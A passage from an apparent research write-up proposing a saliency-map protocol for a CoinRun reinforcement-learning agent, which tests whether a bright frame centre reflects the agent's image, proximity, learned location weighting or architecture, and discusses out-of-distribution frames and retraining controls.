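Each set should come with several backgrounds, such as plain black, plain grey and the game's own artwork. The network may respond differently to a figure in mid-air than to one standing on the ground, so each set should also include a version with a floor across the whole width of the frame. The figure can then move sideways while what is under its feet stays the same.

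The tests need 588 frames, which is manageable. A grid of 25 positions, three objects and three backgrounds gives 225 frames with a single object and 3 empty ones. Placing the agent at 5 of the positions and a saw at each of the other 24, against each background, adds 360. For one trained network and 20 untrained copies, there are 12,348 maps to compute for each output and saliency method.

To test for the proximity effect, the experimenter has to vary distance from the agent separately from distance from the centre. For example, suppose the centre is at (32, 32) and the agent is at (12, 12), measured in pixels from the top left. Saws at (20, 12) and (44, 12) are both about 23 pixels from the centre, but the first is 8 pixels from the agent and the second is 32. A difference in saliency between them suggests a proximity effect. A saw at (4, 12) is also 8 pixels from the agent but about 34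 from the centre, so comparing it with the saw at (20, 12) tests the effect of distance from the centre instead. The saw at (4, 12) is close to the border, which can have its own effect, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with the agent in other places.

The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the bright centre | Agent's figure away from the centre | Decoy at the centre | Saw next to an off-centre agent | Untrained copies |
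|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's image | As bright as at the centre | Much dimmer than the agent there | No brighter than a distant saw | Figure no brighter than decoy |
| Proximity to the agent | Any nearby object is bright, wherever the agent is | No brighter than elsewhere | Brighter than a distant saw | No effect of distance |
| Learned weight on the location | Dimmer than at the centre | Brighter than elsewhere | No brighter than a distant saw | Little or no centre effect |
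| Architecture | Dimmer than at the centre | Brighter than elsewhere | No brighter than a distant saw | Same centre effect |
| Visibility of the figure | As bright as at the centre | About as bright as the agent there | No brighter than a distant saw | Figure and decoy both bright |

"Distant" here means further from the agent but at the same distance from the centre. Changing the background helps to distinguish the last row from the first, because a figure that is bright on the map only because of its contrast should fade against a background of similar colours. A trained agent may also find it harder to locate its figure against such a background, so this comparison needs the untrained copies too.

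The empty frame tests the location most directly, but it needs a method such as the plain gradient, because gradient times input and the blur method would both give a blank map for a black frame.

Real results will probably be mixtures, and an interaction between figure and centre in the two-by-two readings could mean several things. A decoy at the centre could be bright because the network gives weight to that location, or because it treats anything there as the agent. The policy may help distinguish these explanations. If the central decoy makes the agent jump over saws placed just ahead of it, the network is treating the decoy as the figure.

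### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have run this full crossing of objects and positions on the saliency maps of a trained agent, though several have done parts of it. The corner-shift benchmark moves objects within the frame, but for image classifiers. Beylier and colleagues' main comparisons between agents don't cross object with position.

*Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) comes close to the proximity test. Its networks learn to predict the future total of signals tied to particular objects. To display what the networks had learned, the researchers put the agent at one square after another while the red and blue goals stayed in place. Each prediction was higher when the agent was near the corresponding object. The display measures outputs, so it needs no attribution formula. But the goals never moved in this display,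 so it doesn't separate the effect of being near the red goal from the effect of being in that part of the frame.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report a behavioural version of the empty frame, a maze with no goal. Their agent still consistently moved towards the top right corner. Since there was no object to attract the agent, this habit is tied to a location or direction.

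### Frames that the network never met in training

The main objection to the protocol is that its frames are unlike those the agent was trained on, so the agent's response might be caused by their unfamiliarity rather than by anything it uses in play.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make this objection more precise. They point out that if removing a feature lowers a network's output, the removal unambiguously caused the drop. How the network would have responded if it had met such inputs in training is a question about a different network.

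They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data, but training does little to determine the response to an unfamiliar input. That response depends more on the random starting weights and on design choices. Their example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a blank token always produces the same input, which never occurred in training. An explanation based on the difference between the outputs for the word and the blank therefore partly explains an arbitrary number. The value of an empty CoinRun frame could be arbitrary in the same way.

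One can check this by training several agents that differ only in their random starting weights and comparing their saliency maps, which requires only computing time. If the maps are similar for ordinary frames but very different for frames with the agent in a corner, the corner maps are weak evidence of what training on CoinRun teaches. If the maps are similar for both kinds of frame, the random starting weights are less likely to be the cause.

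There is good evidence that the problem can be serious for game-playing agents. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of Amidar in which they could change one thing at a time. When they changed only the player's starting position, a trained agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a single segment of the board. An agent trained with random starting positions collected 90% as much reward as the original did in the ordinary game, so the task was not much harder. The original agent also overestimated the value of these unfamiliar situations.

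One reply is to move the figure gradually, by 2, 4, 8 and then 16 pixels, instead of straight to a corner. The smallest shifts stay close to ordinary frames. In the earlier table, the central reading is 12 with the agent and 6 without it. If the reading falls steadily as the figure leaves the central patch, the 6 is easier to trust. A sudden jump while most of the figure is still in the patch would suggest that the network has stopped processing the frame normally, or that the shift interacts with the stride of its filters. The experimenter could also fade the figure out, though a half-transparent figure is unfamiliar too.

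Besides confirming that the value still drops when a saw appears, the experimenter can test the agent's behaviour by shifting the crop by a fixed amount throughout each level and counting how many levels the agent completes. Witty and colleagues compared the activity of the network's last layer on altered and training frames, and found that the agents did worst in the situations where this activity was furthest from anything in training.

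If the agent fails these checks, the experiment still shows that it depends on being in the middle of the frame. But its off-centre maps then come from a network that no longer plays properly, so they can't be used to work out how much of the brightness in ordinary play is due to the agent's position and how much to the frame centre. The protocol therefore works best for agents that tolerate some displacement, which may be the ones that put the least weight on the centre.

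The remaining option is to retrain the agent so that its training data includes frames like the constructed ones. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers by adding a copy of each training example with many of its words removed. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, and the networks handled missing words much better. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) discusses a related method, which removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network on what is left and measures its accuracy. For a game, the equivalent would be to train with a camera that varies the agent's position in the frame.

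The drawback is that the camera affects what an agent learns. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents with the same architecture to carry objects to a bed in a grid world. Some had a fixed view of the whole 9 by 9 room, and others had a 5 by 5 view centred on the agent. With objects they had never carried, the agents with the fixed view succeeded 40% of the time and those with the centred view 60%. Each group had only five agents, but the difference was statistically significant, and control experiments showed that the smaller view alone did not explain it. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) also reports faster training and better generalisation with a camera centred on the agent.

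Retraining an agent with a shifted camera produces a different agent, but comparing its saliency maps with the original's can still show what an agent learns from a centred camera. If both agents receive the same constructed frames and only the original gives extra weight to an empty centre, the likely cause is the centred camera used in its training.

Hill and colleagues suspect that keeping the agent in a constant place in the frame helped, whether or not that place was the centre. Fixing the agent somewhere else would therefore be a useful variant. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes an environment where the view shifts to keep the agent in the top left square and the scene wraps around at the edges. The bright patch should appear at the top left if training teaches the network to give weight to the agent's usual place, but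 stay in the middle if the architecture is responsible.

The input in that environment has a separate layer for each type of item and one for the walls, but none for the agent, so a bright top left square could only come from the location, the objects there or the method. Training a CoinRun agent with an invisible figure could provide the same control. The agent would lose the information in the figure's pose and might play worse, but a bright centre in its maps could not be a response to the figure's image.
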